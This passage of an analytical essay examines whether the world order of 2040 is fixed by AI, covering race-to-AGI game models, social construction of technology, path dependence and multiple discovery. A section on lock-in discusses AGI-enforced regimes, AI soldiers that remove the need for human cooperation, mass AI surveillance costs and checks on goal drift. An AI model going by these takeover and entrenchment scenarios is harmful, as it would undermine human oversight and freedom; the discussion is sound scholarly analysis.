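The model by Abraham and colleagues is close to the simple race above. Each country develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Arriving first is worth *A*, arriving second is worth *B*, and acceleration by either country costs both of them *c*. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a chance *x* of arriving first, which is less than a half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

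(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is a country's gain from accelerating alone, which is the increase in its chance of being first multiplied by how much better first place is than second. If *c* is larger than this gain, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium however large *c* is, because one country's acceleration is enough to cause the whole loss.

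They also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime, because a country that cheats gives up those benefits for a long time. If AGI may arrive next year, the other countries have little time left to punish cheating. On this reasoning, an agreement would be easier to keep when AGI still seemed far off.

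*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a more pessimistic RAND model. The United States and China begin in a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each makes the rivalry worse. Repeated play can support cooperation in the other RAND model, but here it adds to the instability. Conditions for cooperation appear when Root adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

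Root's sabotage equilibrium differs from mutual racing because each state damages the other's progress as well as hurrying its own. How much damage they could do is disputed. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by another RAND researcher, considers a proposal that states threaten such sabotage to deter each other from seeking AI dominance, and argues that the threat isn't credible without nuclear weapons. Even if sabotage fails as a deterrent, states might still carry out smaller attacks, which would slow a rival somewhat and leave both sides less willing to trust each other.

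None of these models can establish that states are trapped, because the payoffs are assumed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that states value relative capability over absolute safety, because domination by a rival seems immediate and the loss of control over AI seems remote. Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that rational states care most about survival and that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. They conclude that racing would increase the danger of both war between the great powers and losing control of AI, and that the contest is therefore a trust dilemma, like the example with *p* at 0.3. Both conclusions follow logically, but from different assumptions about what governments want and fear.

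### Misjudgement and agreement

States may also fail to do what competition supposedly requires. Meiji Japan modernised its state under foreign pressure, but Qing China failed to, as Haym and Motin (2025) point out in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*. States need an efficient bureaucracy to extract the resources for a strong army, and some are better than others at building that bureaucracy. Fundamental economic change came to China about three decades later than to Japan, and a delay that long starting in 2026 would last well past 2040.

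Defenders of Dafoe's theory can reply that China suffered heavily for its failure, as we would expect under selection. That reply is fair over a century, but 2040 leaves governments little time to learn from actual defeat. Most of the pressure would have to come from their anticipating defeat, and what they anticipate may be wrong. In the same collection as Fearon, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whatever the technology can do. A government that puts *p* at 0.05 when it is really 0.3 will race even against a rival it trusts completely. One that wrongly believes its rival is about to gain a disarming first strike might attack.

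Roussel and colleagues think that beliefs are moving towards restraint. They cite polls, open letters by scientists, a 2023 American executive order on AI safety and international summits. This evidence is rather weak, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and a voter who tells a pollster that AI is dangerous may still not want to let China win. They also acknowledge that a country isn't a single player. An American president may prefer a policy that helps to win the next election over one that serves the country in 2040.

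Competitors can also agree to share the benefits of winning, which reduces the incentive to race, or to make cheating easier to detect. Rivals have sometimes made such agreements in past arms control, but AI is poorly suited to them. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observe that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need extensive access to a country's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to get government contracts and access to markets.

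Such a cartel would use competition for profit to restrain competition for power. It might also protect its members from newcomers, and its rules might not be good for anyone else. But rivals can make this kind of agreement without becoming friends. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a future race can give two selfish competitors a reason to slow down now, as long as each can see what the other is doing.

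## The view that people and institutions decide what technology becomes

In the models of a race to AGI, states can choose how fast to build the technology but not what to build. Scholars in science and technology studies, the field that examines how societies produce knowledge and machines, think the models leave out some of the most important choices. They usually find that a technology took its familiar form after a dispute among groups who wanted different things from it, and that the dispute could have ended differently.

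### How the bicycle got its shape

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, applied a rule from the sociology of science to machines. The rule is to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes. For example, a sociologist should not explain physicists' belief in X-rays by the fact that X-rays exist while explaining their belief in N-rays, which turned out not to exist, by wishful thinking. Similarly, a historian should not explain a machine's success by saying that it worked best, because people may have disagreed about what it was supposed to do.

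Pinch and Bijker's main example is the bicycle. In the 1870s the leading design was the Ordinary, which had a very large front wheel. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists producers, athletic young riders, women cyclists and opponents of cycling among the groups with a view of it. Young men enjoyed its speed and the chance to show off, while others thought it was dangerous. Pinch and Bijker call this *interpretive flexibility*, meaning that different groups see the same object differently, judge it by different tests and so want different designs.

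*Closure* is the end of the dispute, when one design becomes "the" bicycle. Manufacturers can sometimes bring it about by persuading people that a problem is solved, as when they advertise a model as safe. Closure can also come when people find that a design solves a different problem. *The Social Construction* gives the example of the air-filled tyre. John Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration, but few people liked it, since it was ugly and hard to engineer, and sporting cyclists did not mind vibration. The cyclists accepted it because it made them faster. After 1898 people took air tyres and the diamond-shaped frame for granted.

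A determinist can accept nearly all of this. Air tyres are faster on ordinary roads because of the physics of rubber, and no group could have changed that. Cyclists did decide that speed mattered more than looks, but they could choose only among designs that physics allowed. Bicycles in most countries also ended up looking much the same, as one would expect if one design best suited what most riders want.

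The approach has a weakness that matters more for world politics, which is that listing the interested groups does not show how much power each has. Someone who lives beside a data centre and someone who finances it both have views about AI, but the financier can usually do more about them. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* explains that the approach is supposed to end by connecting disputes over design to the wider society, but *The Social Construction of Technology* finds that it has trouble explaining some outcomes and needs ideas about social structure from organisational sociology and political economy.

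### Designs that settle political questions

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) agreed that social forces shape technology but warned against concluding that the machines themselves don't matter. A design can settle a dispute about power and keep it settled after the people who chose the design have gone.

Winner's most famous example is the two hundred or so low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner, following Robert Caro's biography of the planner Robert Moses, says Moses had them built low to keep out twelve-foot-tall buses, and with them the poor and Black passengers who relied on public transport. Later scholars have disputed the story, partly because the parkways were closed to buses anyway.

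Cyrus McCormick II's factory in Chicago is a better example. In the mid-1880s McCormick spent about $500,000 on moulding machines that made worse castings at a higher cost than his skilled workers had. Those workers had organised a union, and McCormick wanted to get rid of it. He abandoned the inefficient machines after three years, as a determinist would predict, but by then the union was gone and the machines had helped him gain power over the workers.

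A design can also redistribute power without anyone intending it. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner blames a long-standing pattern of public research that favoured large farms.

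Winner distinguishes the choice of whether to adopt a technology from choices about its features. Even if nobody can stop AGI, governments and companies might still decide whether it runs on a few companies' computers or on everyone's, and whether it keeps records that a foreign inspector could check. The proposal to give military AI distinct hardware, so that it can be told apart from civilian AI, also concerns a choice about features.

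But Winner also thought that some technologies might require, or strongly favour, a particular political arrangement. He quotes the environmentalist Denis Hayes, who argued that greater use of nuclear power must lead towards authoritarianism. France went on to get most of its electricity from nuclear reactors and remained a democracy, so such claims need checking. But if a claim like this were true of AI, a country that chose to use AI would also be choosing the political arrangement that came with it.

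### Steering without stopping

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, instead of trying to stop technology as a whole. Suppose a new kind of cyberattack will become possible in 2031 and a good defence against it in 2035, leaving societies exposed for four years. If government funding brings the defence three years sooner, they will be exposed for only one. This could work even if both inventions were inevitable, because it changes only their timing. Drago sees no reason in principle why the means of attack must come first: "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields."

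Drago's main precedent is subsidised renewable energy. Subsidies can have a lasting effect if producers learn from experience. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number ever made has doubled. After ten doublings, the price is about 11 per cent of what it was (0.8¹⁰). The first few doublings involve few panels, so a government can pay for them fairly cheaply, and ordinary buyers can take over once the price is low enough.

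The cost figures support Drago. Electricity from a new large solar plant cost about 90 per cent less in 2024 than in 2010, and was usually cheaper than electricity from a new fossil-fuel plant. But he overstates deployment when he puts renewables at close to half of total electricity production. In 2024 they supplied about a third of the world's electricity. Hydroelectric dams, a much older technology, accounted for nearly half of that third, and solar and wind together supplied about 15 per cent of all electricity. The world also burned a record amount of coal that year. So governments did help to create a competitive substitute for fossil fuels, but decades after the first subsidies it had not replaced them.

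Drago wants the same for AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. He expects it to improve quickly because individual customers outnumber companies and give faster feedback. But revenue and experience from assistants could also speed up automation. Solar panels did nothing to make coal cheaper, whereas the same general-purpose model can often assist a worker or replace one.

Some of Drago's proposals avoid this better than others. One is to build powerful but narrow systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins but cannot manage an office. Another, which his company, Workshop Labs, is working on, is to give people AI systems that are trained on their own data and act only in their interests. He admits he cannot guarantee success.

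### Petrov and Arkhipov

Critics of determinism also point to single decisions that may have prevented a nuclear war. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. He was right; a satellite had malfunctioned. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships were dropping depth charges around a Soviet submarine armed with a nuclear torpedo. By the usual account, two of its senior officers were willing to fire the torpedo and the third, Vasili Arkhipov, refused.

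These cases are easy to exaggerate, because Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate and might have had doubts of their own. But if either man had even a modest chance of preventing a nuclear war, then nuclear technology did not determine the world order that followed. The same weapons could have led to a war that left power distributed very differently.

The critics infer from such cases that a few people at a few moments have far more influence than everyone else, and that small differences accumulate until histories diverge. The second inference is weaker, because accidents can also cancel out, as the random timing of individual atomic decays does in a large lump of uranium. Other events would not cancel out the effects of a nuclear war, but most decisions matter less than that.

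One can also reply that the cases show that the future is open to accident more than to planning. Nobody in 1983 had chosen Petrov for his willingness to doubt his instruments, and ordinary citizens had no say in what he did. Both men also prevented something, whereas building a treaty or an alliance takes many people many years, and one officer's good judgement cannot substitute for that.

This reply is mostly right, but institutions can plan for accidents. Arkhipov's refusal mattered because firing the torpedo required his consent. Suppose each officer in such a crisis has an even chance of wanting to fire, independently of the others. The chance of a launch is one in four if two officers must agree, and one in eight if three must agree. A navy can therefore lower the risk of war by requiring a third officer's consent, without knowing who will be aboard or what they will decide. Governments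 could make similar rules about which military decisions AI may take alone.

### Who says that AI is inevitable

A third argument is that people call AI inevitable because it suits them, and that the claim can help to make itself true.

Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* analyzes six hearings held by a Senate subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach classified the witnesses by affiliation and grouped passages from the hearings by theme. Industry witnesses and senators shared the beliefs that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that it was inevitable, and that American companies were building it in line with American values.

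The hearings do not establish Leach's claim that industry shaped what the senators believed. William Dally of Nvidia said that the AI genie was already out of the bottle. Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor, but he did so at the first hearing and Dally testified at the third, so Booker cannot have got it from Dally's testimony. The senators also heard from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists who had signed an open letter calling for a pause. Eight of the 21 witnesses came directly from technology companies, though Leach also links several academics and former employees to the industry.

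Leach finds it contradictory that the industry called AI inevitable but also warned that strict rules would make it stagnate. Both claims can be true, since a strict American law might drive companies abroad without stopping AI. But the law would then affect which country leads, and that is a large part of what people want to know about the world order of 2040.

Emilio Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary* is a close reading of two essays from autumn 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's much longer *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett finds four moves in both:

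- The writer disclaims the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets and goes on to predict a doubling of the human lifespan.
- The writer presents AI as the next step in a long history. Altman sums up years of research and investment in the words "deep learning worked".
- The writer admits risks, but they do not change the optimistic conclusion.
- The writer describes a future that seems to need companies like his own, without discussing their commercial interests.

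Barkett takes the similarity between the essays by Altman and Amodei, who are rivals, as a sign that their position in the industry leads them to tell this kind of story. Two essays are little evidence for that, especially without a comparison to company heads in other positions. The reading also fits Altman better than Amodei, who writes that humanity was heading towards democracy "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Barkett has no evidence on whether readers believed either essay.

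People other than company heads also talk this way. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) find determinism in one text each from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears that AI will wipe out humanity; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to accelerate AI; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which thinks AI will entrench existing injustice. This stretches the word too far, because MIRI predicts catastrophe unless governments halt or strictly control development, which implies that governments have a great deal of leverage.

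### What divides believers from sceptics

Fisher and Severini argue that technical evidence does not settle whether AI will transform society. If they are right, the rhetoric matters more than it otherwise would. They trace the disagreement to three questions that engineering alone can't answer: whether a machine can be intelligent and how we would know, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress will speed up, hold steady or slow down. The answer to the last depends on whether new ideas remove bottlenecks faster than new ones appear.

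Both camps have relied on curves that turned out to be wrong. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a leading sceptic, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent, but about 92 per cent of Americans now use the internet.

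Fisher and Severini's evidence on the limits of AI dates from 2024 or earlier, and much of it no longer holds for the systems of 2026. Their first question also matters less for the world order than they suggest, because a machine that can do a general's or an engineer's work will affect the balance of power whether or not philosophers call it intelligent.

Their most important point is that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. This could happen in the two-state race with a 30 per cent risk of disaster, where a state holds back only if it is more than 62.5 per cent confident that its rival will too. Suppose both governments are 70 per cent confident, and speeches about an unstoppable race then lower this to 50. Both will now race, and each will take the other's behaviour as proof that the speeches were right. But when the risk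 is only 10 per cent, both race whatever they expect, so beliefs about inevitability can decide the outcome only where restraint was already possible.

People who feel powerless sometimes resist. Devlin (2026), in *Down with AI doom*, reports that 70 per cent of respondents to a King's College London survey thought it would be difficult or impossible for them to avoid AI. Devlin thinks this feeling is increasing resentment of the big technology companies, and points to copyright lawsuits and marches against data centres.

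### The determinist's reply

Determinists such as Mechanize's founders could answer that a commercial interest in a claim does not make it false. Barkett accepts this and says the point is not that Altman and Amodei are wrong. People with no AI company to promote, including Vernor Vinge in 1983, have also thought AI unstoppable. Critics of determinism can have commercial interests too, since Drago's company would benefit if investors agreed with him.

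The evidence for choice is also limited, because it comes from small-scale cases. Cyclists, factory owners and tomato growers made their choices inside a single country or market, and bicycle design did not affect which states won wars. Allan Dafoe's theory is consistent with these cases, because it says that choices visible at a small scale may disappear when states compete over long periods. To answer it, defenders of choice would need cases in which a decision about a militarily or economically important technology changed which states were powerful or what rules they followed, and in which competitors did not soon undo the change.

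They would also have to show that somebody could have foreseen the effect well enough to aim for it. Otherwise the cases would be like Petrov's, and the order of 2040 might be undetermined even though nobody could choose it. The date makes their task easier in one respect, because a choice made in 2027 has to survive only thirteen years of competition to shape the world of 2040. McCormick kept his machines for only three years, and the union had not returned by the time he scrapped them.

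## The view that the future is open now but may soon be fixed

People may be able to choose the world order in 2027 but no longer by 2037. Someone who holds this view can agree with the defenders of choice about the present and with the determinists about the near future. The view relies on path dependence, in which a process's outcome depends on the order of its early steps, including accidental ones. It also relies on the claim that AI could make a world order much harder to undo than any earlier one.

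### How small events settle an outcome

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where everybody gets a car at about the same time and nobody cares which side of the road to drive on. Each side has increasing returns, meaning that it becomes more attractive as more people choose it. At first drivers use both sides. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else joins it. An event as small as a dog running into the road on the first morning might decide which side wins. Nobody could have predicted the winner, it need not be the better side, and small rewards for switching would not change the outcome afterwards.

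Many other goods have diminishing returns. Developers build hydroelectric dams on the best sites first, so each further dam costs more and buyers turn to other sources of power. In such markets, the effects of early accidents average out.

Arthur's model of two competing techniques has a clear point of no return. In the version in Puffert's *Path Dependence*, some buyers prefer A and others prefer B. A buyer gets 10 from their favourite and 8 from the other, plus 1 for every ten people who have already adopted the chosen technique. Once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, even people who prefer B do better with A, so B never recovers. If the two kinds of buyer are equally common and arrive in random order, each new buyer before that point is equally likely to choose A or B. One additional adopter of A then raises its chance of winning by 1/42, or about 2.4 percentage points, whether that person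 comes early or late, but once the lead passes 20, another adopter has no effect on which technique wins.

The most famous real case is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces it to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs soon avoided the jamming. But touch typing, which appeared late in that decade, was adapted to QWERTY from the start. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. Rival manufacturers switched to QWERTY because they could change their keys cheaply, while typists could not easily retrain. David adds that expectations can magnify a small lead, because people may choose a system just because they expect it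 to win.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the claim that the market had chosen the worse keyboard, finding virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to the later Dvorak layout. David had cited a wartime Navy study in which retraining typists on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days. In Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), Liebowitz and Margolis explain that August Dvorak, who owned the layout's patent, reportedly ran the study himself, and that the study measured the QWERTY group's starting speed in a way that cut the group's measured improvement by almost half. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) cites a 2009 laboratory experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stay with an inferior product and found none.

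This is convincing about efficiency, but it does little to show that QWERTY had to win. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's explanation of how it won, which was that typing schools and manuals taught touch typing on it first. If two keyboards are about equally good, it is easier to believe that either could have won. Similarly, a world order led by China and one led by the United States might be equally efficient but very different to live under.

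Their theoretical objection matters more for 2040. People who foresee a bad outcome can sometimes coordinate to avoid it. In another of Arthur's examples, A is worth 10 to its first buyer and B only 4, but B's value rises three times as much with each adoption. Buyers who think only of themselves keep picking A. After ninety purchases A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if those buyers had chosen it instead. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that a supplier of B could sell below cost at first. Here, subsidies totalling about 63 across the first twenty buyers would be enough. So a bad outcome becomes locked in only if nobody foresees it in time, or if those who do can't pay for the alternative or organise it.

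### What one extra ball can do

David compares the competition between keyboards to an urn scheme named after the mathematician George Pólya. An urn holds one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Red's share fluctuates at first and then settles. It could settle anywhere between 0 and 1, with an expected value of 1/2.

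One extra red ball at the start raises red's expected share to 2/3, because each draw leaves the share unchanged on average. With two red balls and one blue, for example, red's share has a 2/3 chance of rising to 3/4 and a 1/3 chance of falling to 2/4, and 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 2/4 = 2/3. If the extra ball goes in when the urn already holds 50 of each colour, red's expected share rises only to 51/101, or about 50.5 per cent.

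| Balls in the urn when someone adds one red | Red's expected final share | Chance that red ends with a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 blue | 50% → 66.7% | 50% → 75% |
| 10 red, 10 blue | 50% → 52.4% | 50% → 58.8% |
| 50 red, 50 blue | 50% → 50.5% | 50% → 54.0% |

The late ball still adds four percentage points to red's chance of a majority because the two colours are level. In most urns that have grown to 100 balls, one colour is well ahead, and the average effect of an extra red ball across all urns of that size is only about half a point. A late choice can therefore matter a good deal, but usually only when the contest is still close.

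Influence fades gradually in the urn, whereas in Arthur's model it stays the same until it suddenly vanishes. The urn also shows that a fixed outcome need not be a monopoly. The share of red balls could settle at 60 per cent for ever, much as two great powers might settle into a lasting balance. With stronger feedback, one colour takes over the urn. But these models don't allow for anyone overthrowing the system itself, as people sometimes do in world politics.

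### Critical junctures and postwar settlements

Historical institutionalists, political scientists who study how institutions form and persist, have borrowed these ideas. *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics* (Pierson 2000) argues that small or accidental events can have large political consequences and that some courses of action are almost impossible to reverse once a country has started on them. On this account, long stretches of stability alternate with critical junctures, short periods when choices have unusually large and lasting effects. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen 2007) defines a juncture by how much more likely choices are to affect the outcome than at other times, which is close to saying that leverage is temporarily high. A country can therefore pass through a juncture without changing anything.

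The comparison with keyboards has limits. The political scientist Herman Schwartz doubts that forces like increasing returns are widespread in politics, where people with power can deliberately remake institutions. Page (2006) observes in *Path Dependence* that scholars now apply the term to almost any process in which they can claim to find increasing returns. Historians also tend to identify junctures by what lasted afterwards, which makes them harder to recognise in advance.

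John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) is the best-known application of this idea to world order. It studies the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945, when a great war had destroyed the old order and left one state much stronger than the rest. The winner can dominate the others, withdraw, or use its advantage to build institutions. Building institutions can be the shrewdest choice because the winner's lead will shrink. Like the supplier who sells below cost, the winner makes a sacrifice early. It accepts some limits on its own power, and in return weaker states, which fear being dominated or abandoned, agree to rules that may still favour it decades later.

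In 1815 the victors over Napoleon agreed to consult one another about threats to the peace, and they avoided war among themselves until the Crimean War in the 1850s. After 1945 the United States helped to found the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and NATO, all of which still exist. The settlement of 1919 was much less successful. President Woodrow Wilson wanted a League of Nations with the United States in it, but in the Senate's final vote, in March 1920, the treaty fell seven votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Wilson had urged Democrats to reject that version because of the reservations attached to it. A few senators and one stubborn president clearly had a large influence on the rules of the postwar order, though American membership might not have prevented the Second World War.

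The orders of 1815 and 1945 were still in place fourteen years after their settlements, which is as long as the time from 2026 to 2040. The order of 1919 was breaking down by that point, with Japan and Germany both announcing in 1933 that they were leaving the League. So an order can easily last long enough to shape the world of 2040, even without AI to sustain it.

Rules can also outlast the distribution of power that produced them. The main victors of 1945 or their successors still hold the five permanent seats on the UN Security Council, and no amendment to the UN Charter can take effect without the consent of all five. India has no permanent seat, although it is now the most populous country. But the Charter did not preserve the British and French empires, and both countries are much weaker relative to others than in 1945.

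### How AI could make an order last

*Lock-in* usually means a state of affairs that has become very hard to reverse. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) count a feature of the future as locked in at some moment if an observer would have been notably uncertain about it before then and much less uncertain afterwards. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years. They say much less about how likely this is, though they give reasons to think that at least some people would want significant stability.

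Institutions normally drift because people die and their successors want different things. An AI system's goals are stored as data, which people can copy exactly. Suppose each copy of a record has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing a certain error. Using the majority version reduces the chance of error to 0.03 per cent with three copies and 0.001 per cent with five. This does not protect against a mistake that all the copies share, such as a badly specified goal.

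Exact copies of the data would not be enough, because an AI might change its goals as it learns about the world. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a dominant power that trains an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, then puts it in charge of the police and army. As a safeguard, the power keeps the original AGI and periodically reloads it to check that the working versions still agree with it. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Two rival states could enforce a treaty in a similar way, if each could verify what the other's military AI was designed to do.

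All of this requires AI that reliably has the goals its makers intended, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution would find this easier, since it could use slow and expensive methods and ban competing systems. But they are less sure that goals would stay stable than that data would.

Automation could also remove a ruler's dependence on other people. Coups and revolutions often succeed because soldiers change sides or refuse to fire. A regime with loyal AI soldiers, police and engineers would not need anybody's cooperation, and it could afford to watch its opponents closely. Finnveden and colleagues estimated that the computing power for one AI watcher cost about 10 dollars an hour in 2022, assuming that it needs roughly as much computation as a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost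 700 trillion dollars a year, several times world output. They also estimated that the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the annual cost would be between 24 billion and 28 trillion dollars by 2040. Many governments could afford the low figure, and the high one is about a quarter of what the world produced in 2023. A regime would probably not have to watch everyone so closely, though.

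The remaining mechanism is a lasting lead for the first mover. MacAskill expects AI that improves AI to make growth speed up, so that a small lead could soon become decisive. With ordinary exponential growth, a leader six months ahead stays ahead of its rival by the same proportion, and is always about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year. The ratio grows if the leader's capability is instead 1 ÷ (*T* − *t*), where *t* is the date and *T* is a date at which the formula gives infinity. (Real growth would have to slow down before then.) A leader six months ahead is then 1.1 times as capable as its rival five years before *T*, twice as capable six months before, and eleven times as capable eighteen days before. The rival can fall that far behind without making any mistakes, but it could catch up by stealing or copying the leader's systems, and nuclear weapons might still protect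 it in the meantime.

MacAskill also thinks that rulers could start the process before they have the means to finish it. A world government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". How long the regime would last depends on the risk of failure at each stage. If that risk stays at 10 per cent, the regime has a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten stages, which would take more than 10,000 years, but it is certain to fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves at each stage, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely.

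### Whether such an order would hold

Rulers have promised permanence before, but Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted only twelve years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that foreign enemies, ageing leaders, new technologies and internal revolts ended past regimes, and that advanced AI could remove all of these causes. The historical evidence on ageing is weaker than one might expect. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which dictators who did not age would have stayed in power only four years longer on average, which suggests that most dictators lose power for other reasons.

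Foreign enemies are a more serious problem for the argument. Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which means that its foreign rivals have already lost. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his argument for the importance of this century, and accepts that competition between societies could prevent it. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill confuses a takeover by one power that forbids change with competition that gradually favours certain values without anyone being in charge. Someone could choose the result only if there were a takeover.

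MacAskill answers that an order with several powers could also become permanent if defence were much easier than attack, since no power could then conquer another. He concedes that defenders have never kept such an advantage. Castles and trenches favoured them until somebody invented a way past.

New inventions are likely to keep disrupting the world order for some time. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David (2000) describes lock-in as a state that a system leaves only when an outside force or shock changes it. The regulated American telephone monopoly was locked in until microwave transmission, which arrived in the 1950s, undermined it. Advanced AI would produce many more such shocks before technology matured, and Finnveden and colleagues expect a great deal of turmoil during that period. AI might therefore destabilize the order of 2040 and still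 make a much later order permanent.

Nobody has shown that the future will be fixed before 2040. In August 2025, MacAskill quoted a forecast that gave a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045. Finnveden and colleagues do not claim that very stable institutions would be feasible as soon as AGI arrived. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future will be, which would leave most of that variance in 2100.

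A lead need not be permanent to shape the order of 2040, however. A country that gained a decisive lead in 2030 would only have to keep it for ten years. The weak version of the view, that choices made in the next few years could settle most of what the order of 2040 looks like, is therefore much easier to believe than the claims about millions of years. It is also less distinctive, because the winners of 1945 settled most of the order of the following years without AI.

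### Moving first or waiting

People who think the future may soon be fixed disagree about what to do before then. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States and its allies must keep a clear lead over China. David, writing about technical standards, gave nearly the opposite advice. He thought governments should often wait until people know more before making commitments that cannot be undone, though he accepted that waiting also has disadvantages.

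The urn illustrates their disagreement. Suppose someone may add one ball, wants the better colour to end with a majority, and is 60 per cent sure which colour that is. Adding a ball at the start raises the chosen colour's chance of a majority by 25 percentage points. Because the choice may be wrong, the expected gain is 25 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 5 points. After two draws, the average effect of a ball has fallen to about 14.6 points, so waiting that long is better only if the person will by then be more than 67 per cent sure. After eighteen draws, the effect has fallen to 2.6 points, so waiting would be worse even if the person were then certain.

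In Arthur's model, by contrast, waiting does no harm until one technology's lead passes the point of no return. Anyone who thinks the world works this way should wait and learn, provided they can tell how close that point is. The history of the QWERTY keyboard suggests that this can be hard to tell. David says Remington's engineers never imagined touch-typing manuals, so they could not have known which of their decisions would be hard to reverse.

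In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that some decisions will have to be made before AI can give better advice on them. Keeping options open may also require early, forceful action, for example to stop any one group from gaining control of everything. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few approved ones, such as voting or moral reflection. Somebody would still have to decide who votes, and that decision might be very hard to revisit.

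The belief that the future will soon be fixed also makes it harder for everyone to wait. In the two-state race with a 30 per cent risk of disaster, both sides could hold back if they trusted each other, because winning was worth only 10. If each government believes the winner will keep its position for good, and so values winning at 20, matching the other's restraint is its best choice only if the risk is at least 53 per cent. At 30 per cent, both would race whatever they expected the other to do.

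## Whether the same inventions would come again if history were rerun

If technology follows a fixed path, a second run of history should produce much the same inventions in much the same order. In 1989 the biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined testing evolution this way, by rewinding the tape of life, erasing it and letting it run again. He expected even a slight early change to send evolution in a radically different direction. The economist Matt Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* (2022), asks whether a rerun of human history would bring back steam engines, railways and computers.

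Nobody can run this experiment. The nearest substitutes are cases in which people who did not know of each other's work faced similar problems.

### What multiple discoveries show

A multiple discovery is one that two or more people make independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of such cases, which they had found in scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks. The list had 148 cases, according to Heleo. At least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway independently, and Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

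By 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 cases in which scientists made the same discovery independently. As the historian John Hedley Brooke recounts, Merton thought that independent discovery was the rule and that discoveries made by only one scientist needed explaining. Scientists race to publish because they expect somebody else to get there soon. Those who lose often drop the work, so a count of independent discoveries leaves them out.

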